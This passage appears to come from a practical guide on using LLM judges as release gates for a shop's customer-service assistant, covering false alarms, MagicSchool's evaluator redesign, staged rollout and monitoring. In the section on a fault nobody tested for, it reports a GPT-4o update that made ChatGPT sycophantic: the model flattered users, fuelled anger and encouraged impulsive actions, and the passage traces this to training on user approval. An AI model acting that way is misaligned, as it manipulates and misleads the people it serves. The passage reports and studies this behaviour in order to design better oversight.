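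A fixed limit takes less work but depends on knowing the false alarm rate. If the real rate were 2%, a limit of six rejections would stop about 81% of faultless releases. Comparing with the current version would stop only about 13%, because both versions would get more false alarms. Comparison therefore suits tone, where the judge's strictness is somewhat arbitrary. Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML*, also prefer comparison with the current model for loosely specified written answers.

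Comparing each release only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline. If the shop tolerates a one-point drop in each release, five releases can lose five points, so it also needs a minimum standard. That standard shouldn't be too low. Maiorano required 80% of tasks to succeed, although early runs had achieved 92% to 95%, so a build could get much worse and still ship. *LLM Readiness Harness* describes an edit that removed a policy reminder from a prompt and raised the violation rate from 0 to 12%. The team reverted the edit, but it would have passed a rule requiring only 80% compliance.

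The shop should also separate new faults from old ones. If the current version makes the same mistake just as often, blocking the new one does not protect customers from it. The shop should still fix the mistake and, if it is serious, may need to take the current version offline.

Confirming a rejection means rechecking the same saved reply. Letting the assistant answer again and counting the better attempt would hide real errors, because a customer usually sees just one attempt. Anthropic points out that an agent with a 75% success rate succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time.

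### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool, the education company from the previous section, shows how false alarms can overwhelm reviewers. Its products handle millions of messages from teachers and students each month. The company uses 21 evaluators, each a judge model with a rubric for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis. The evaluators support launch checks and send suspected failures to analysts. A separate system moderates live conversations.

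*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs et al.) reports that AI evaluators flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second model re-examined those failures and did not confirm 94% of them. In one incident, a vendor upgraded a judge model, and the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team then had to spend time establishing that the judge had changed and the product had not got worse.

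MagicSchool made three changes:

1. It introduced *unanimous-fail panels*, which run one judge up to five times and flag a response only if every run fails it. The panel stops at the first pass, so most cases cost little more than one run. Split cases go into a separate, lower-priority record.
2. It chose a model for each evaluator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled many judgements about tone and teaching, for example, while GPT-5.4 checked mathematics and structure.
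3. It softened many of the rubrics. Depending on the evaluator, a response now fails only if the fault is unambiguous, dominates the response, or is clear from the response as a whole instead of from one item on a checklist.

The rubric for excessive praise shows the effect of the third change. It used to fail a response for three phrases of praise close together, even if the response also gave a student useful corrections. It now fails a response only if there are at least five phrases and the praise visibly crowds out the teaching.

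The team measured the changes on 2,482 synthetic edge cases and 570 deliberately egregious failures.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the edge cases, from all evaluators | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of flags that were correct) | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Median share of edge cases flagged by an evaluator | 1.9% | 0.04% |
| Egregious failures caught by the weakest evaluator | 73.3% | 100% |

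The largest reduction in flags came from the evaluator for shallow answers, which went from flagging 54.7% of the edge cases to 0.12%.

The team changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. In an early trial on three evaluators, moving from one run to three reduced flags by about 40% with the same rubrics. If three runs reduced the shop's false alarms by that much, from 0.5% to 0.3%, blocking on any flag would still stop 70% of faultless releases. MagicSchool's records suggest that the rubric changes helped most.

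The evaluator that checked whether responses covered everything the user asked for produced 20 of the 45 remaining false alarms. The main text of *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* counts these 20 flags as wrong, but they are listed as correct in a table note. The main text must be right, because two other evaluators produced 30 of the 43 confirmed failures, which leaves only 13 for all the rest.

The improvement in precision is less certain than it appears, because people checked all 88 later flags, while fixed rules helped decide which of the 4,002 earlier flags were wrong. Answers that seem wrongly flagged can also contain real errors of another kind. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 answers that avoided a planted error but that judges had flagged anyway, and found a different mistake in 22 of them.

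MagicSchool also tuned its evaluators on the same edge cases it used to measure them, so they may do worse on new ones. It did not deploy five other evaluators that checked whether responses followed long sets of instructions. Their best versions still flagged 2% to 21% of the edge cases. The team now plans to write separate evaluators for the most important instructions.

### What synthetic failures and unanimous panels miss

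MagicSchool kept an egregious case only if a person and several AI judges agreed that it was a failure, which excluded failures that those judges tended to miss. Each evaluator was tested on only 12 to 79 cases. An evaluator that caught all 12 could still have a true catch rate as low as 73.5%, and one that caught all 79 could have a rate as low as 95.4%.

MagicSchool used synthetic cases because real failures were too rare in random samples, but error rates on constructed cases may not carry over to real ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found large differences for judges that looked for missing facts in clinical notes. One method's false alarm rate rose from 2.7% on constructed notes to 22.4% on real ones, and another's rose from 6.2% to 44.2%. Some of those alarms may have been correct, because the real notes could contain undiscovered omissions. Both methods also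 caught more of the known omissions in the real notes. The shop can use invented replies to check that its judge catches obvious errors, but it should set its limits using real replies.

Requiring a unanimous vote to reject a reply reduces false alarms, partly because more borderline replies pass. If the judge rejects a mildly rude reply in 70% of runs and the runs are independent, a panel of three rejects it 34% of the time and a panel of five 17%. A panel of five would still reject a blatantly rude reply 95% of the time if single runs reject it 99% of the time. This may be a good tradeoff for tone. Rohlfs and colleagues consider it acceptable for a queue that informs product decisions, but not for moderating live conversations.

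For policy claims, the shop may prefer a second judge that can only add rejections. *Grading the Unannotated* (2026) used this approach to grade the results of a skill-extraction contest. A judge from another model family re-examined 31,557 items that had passed the first judge's early checks. It could only lower grades, and it lowered 6,449. This added only about 1% to the number of judge calls. Adding a second judge would give the shop more false alarms, so staff would need to confirm the rejections.

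The softer rubrics also need care, because a rule that counts a fault only if it dominates the response would miss a wrong deadline in an otherwise helpful reply. MagicSchool applied that rule to qualities such as writing style and depth, but not to factual accuracy.

### A fault that nobody tested for

A gate can fail even when every check in it works. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

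OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the sycophantic update. The offline tests generally looked good, as did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

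The user tests were probably not an independent check, because OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it uses the same kind of rating in A/B tests. OpenAI believes this reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. If a model is trained partly to win users' approval, testing whether users approve of it can miss the harm that approval-seeking causes.

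By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, including deception and personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned new tests for sycophancy and an early test that users could opt into.

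Anthropic had a similar problem in April 2026, when it told its coding assistant to keep most final responses under 100 words. Weeks of internal testing found no regression, but after complaints about quality, the company ran broader tests, and one showed a 3% drop. It removed the instruction four days after launch, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company now plans to run broad tests on each model whenever it changes these instructions, and to release risky changes more gradually.

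The shop could make the same kind of mistake by asking its assistant to be more accommodating. The new version might start encouraging customers to return things they were happy with, while still stating the policy correctly and politely. Before each release, someone at the shop should read whole conversations without a rubric and be able to stop the release if something seems wrong.

### After the gate approves a release

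Approval should lead to a limited release. If the assistant sends 10,000 refund replies a day and 2% are wrong, a full launch gives 200 customers wrong information on the first day. Releasing it to 5% of customers first would reduce that to about 10. The shop should decide in advance what would stop the rollout, and track results separately for each topic. In experiments by Li, a monitor that combined all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while one that tracked each topic separately could detect it.

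Staff also need to audit replies that the judge accepted, because checking only its rejections will never reveal a false pass. If 1% of accepted replies are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one wrong reply, and a sample of 400 has a 98% chance. Any errors they find should become new test cases.

The shop should pin the judge to a specific model version where the provider allows it, and save its prompt and settings. Naik and colleagues also log the dataset and policy version behind each decision so that a reviewer can reconstruct it. Chrome for Developers suggests using a cheaper judge for daily checks and a stronger one for final release tests. A shop that does this needs a separate error rate and baseline for each judge.

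If the live pass rate falls, the shop should first regrade its fixed, human-labelled replies. Li's method attributes an alarm about the product to the judge if the scores on these replies shift before the alarm or soon after it. The product could have got worse at the same time, so the shop should also regrade recent replies with the old judge or have staff read some.

A rollback is quick only if the previous version is ready to run. The shop should practise rolling back and check that restoring the old assistant doesn't also restore an old returns policy. It also needs to record who received which reply, so it can contact customers who were promised the wrong refund.

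Finally, the shop should name one person who can overrule the gate, and a deputy. They should be able to stop a release that passed every check or approve one that failed. Each override needs a written reason and a review date. If the same check keeps producing overrides, the shop should fix the check or stop letting it block releases.

### A planning table

This table brings the controls together with the failures from earlier sections.

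| Failure mode | Warning sign | Test before launch | Control | When to test again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge lacks the right policy | It accepts any plausible deadline | Change 30 days to 60 in good replies | Supply the policy in force for each order | Policy or document store changes |
| Judge cannot do the task | It accepts plausible but wrong refund amounts | Have it answer the questions itself | Use a program or verified reference answers | New kinds of calculation appear |
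| People disagree about the standard | Staff give the same reply different labels | Have two people label replies independently | Narrow the criteria and don't block on disputed ones | Rubric changes |
| Style sways the judge | New version wins mainly when its replies are longer or better formatted | Swap the order and remove formatting | Compare versions in the same format and both orders | Assistant's style changes |
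| Verdicts vary between runs | Saved replies get different verdicts | Grade the same replies several times | Repeat close cases and send splits to staff | Judge's prompt or settings change |
| Judge model changes | Scores on saved replies shift | Regrade the labelled replies with the new judge | Pin the version and reset pass marks | Any new model version |
| Judges share mistakes | They agree with one another but not with staff | Count the errors they make together | Use programs and staff for serious cases | A judge in the panel changes |
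| Team tunes the product to the judge | Pass rate rises but hidden accuracy does not | Run the hidden check | Keep hidden cases out of development | Repeated tuning, or heavy use of the hidden cases |
| False alarms pile up | Staff dismiss most flags | Calculate how many flags a faultless release would get | Confirm flags before blocking | Test set grows or flags become less accurate |
| Nobody tests for the fault | Testers are uneasy or customers make new complaints | Read conversations without a rubric | Release in stages and let a named person stop it | A new kind of complaint appears |
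| Customers' questions change | New topics appear in live conversations | Compare test questions with recent ones | Audit accepted replies by topic | New products, countries or sales seasons |

Some triggers require only partial revalidation. After a small change to the judge's prompt, the shop can start by having the judge regrade the labelled replies, and collect new labels only if the verdicts change. A new returns policy takes more work, because some of the old labels may now be wrong. New kinds of questions always need new labels, because the old replies don't test how the judge handles them.

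The shop also needs to test the judge on a regular schedule, even if no trigger occurs. *PromptOps* (2026) uses *judge drift* to mean that an unchanged judge agrees less than it used to with the standard people want it to apply. This can happen because customers ask different things or the policy changes, and regrading old replies against old labels would not reveal it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* recommends periodic revalidation as well as monitoring for drift. Every three months, the shop could have staff label a fresh random sample of replies, including some that the judge accepted, and recalculate both error rates.
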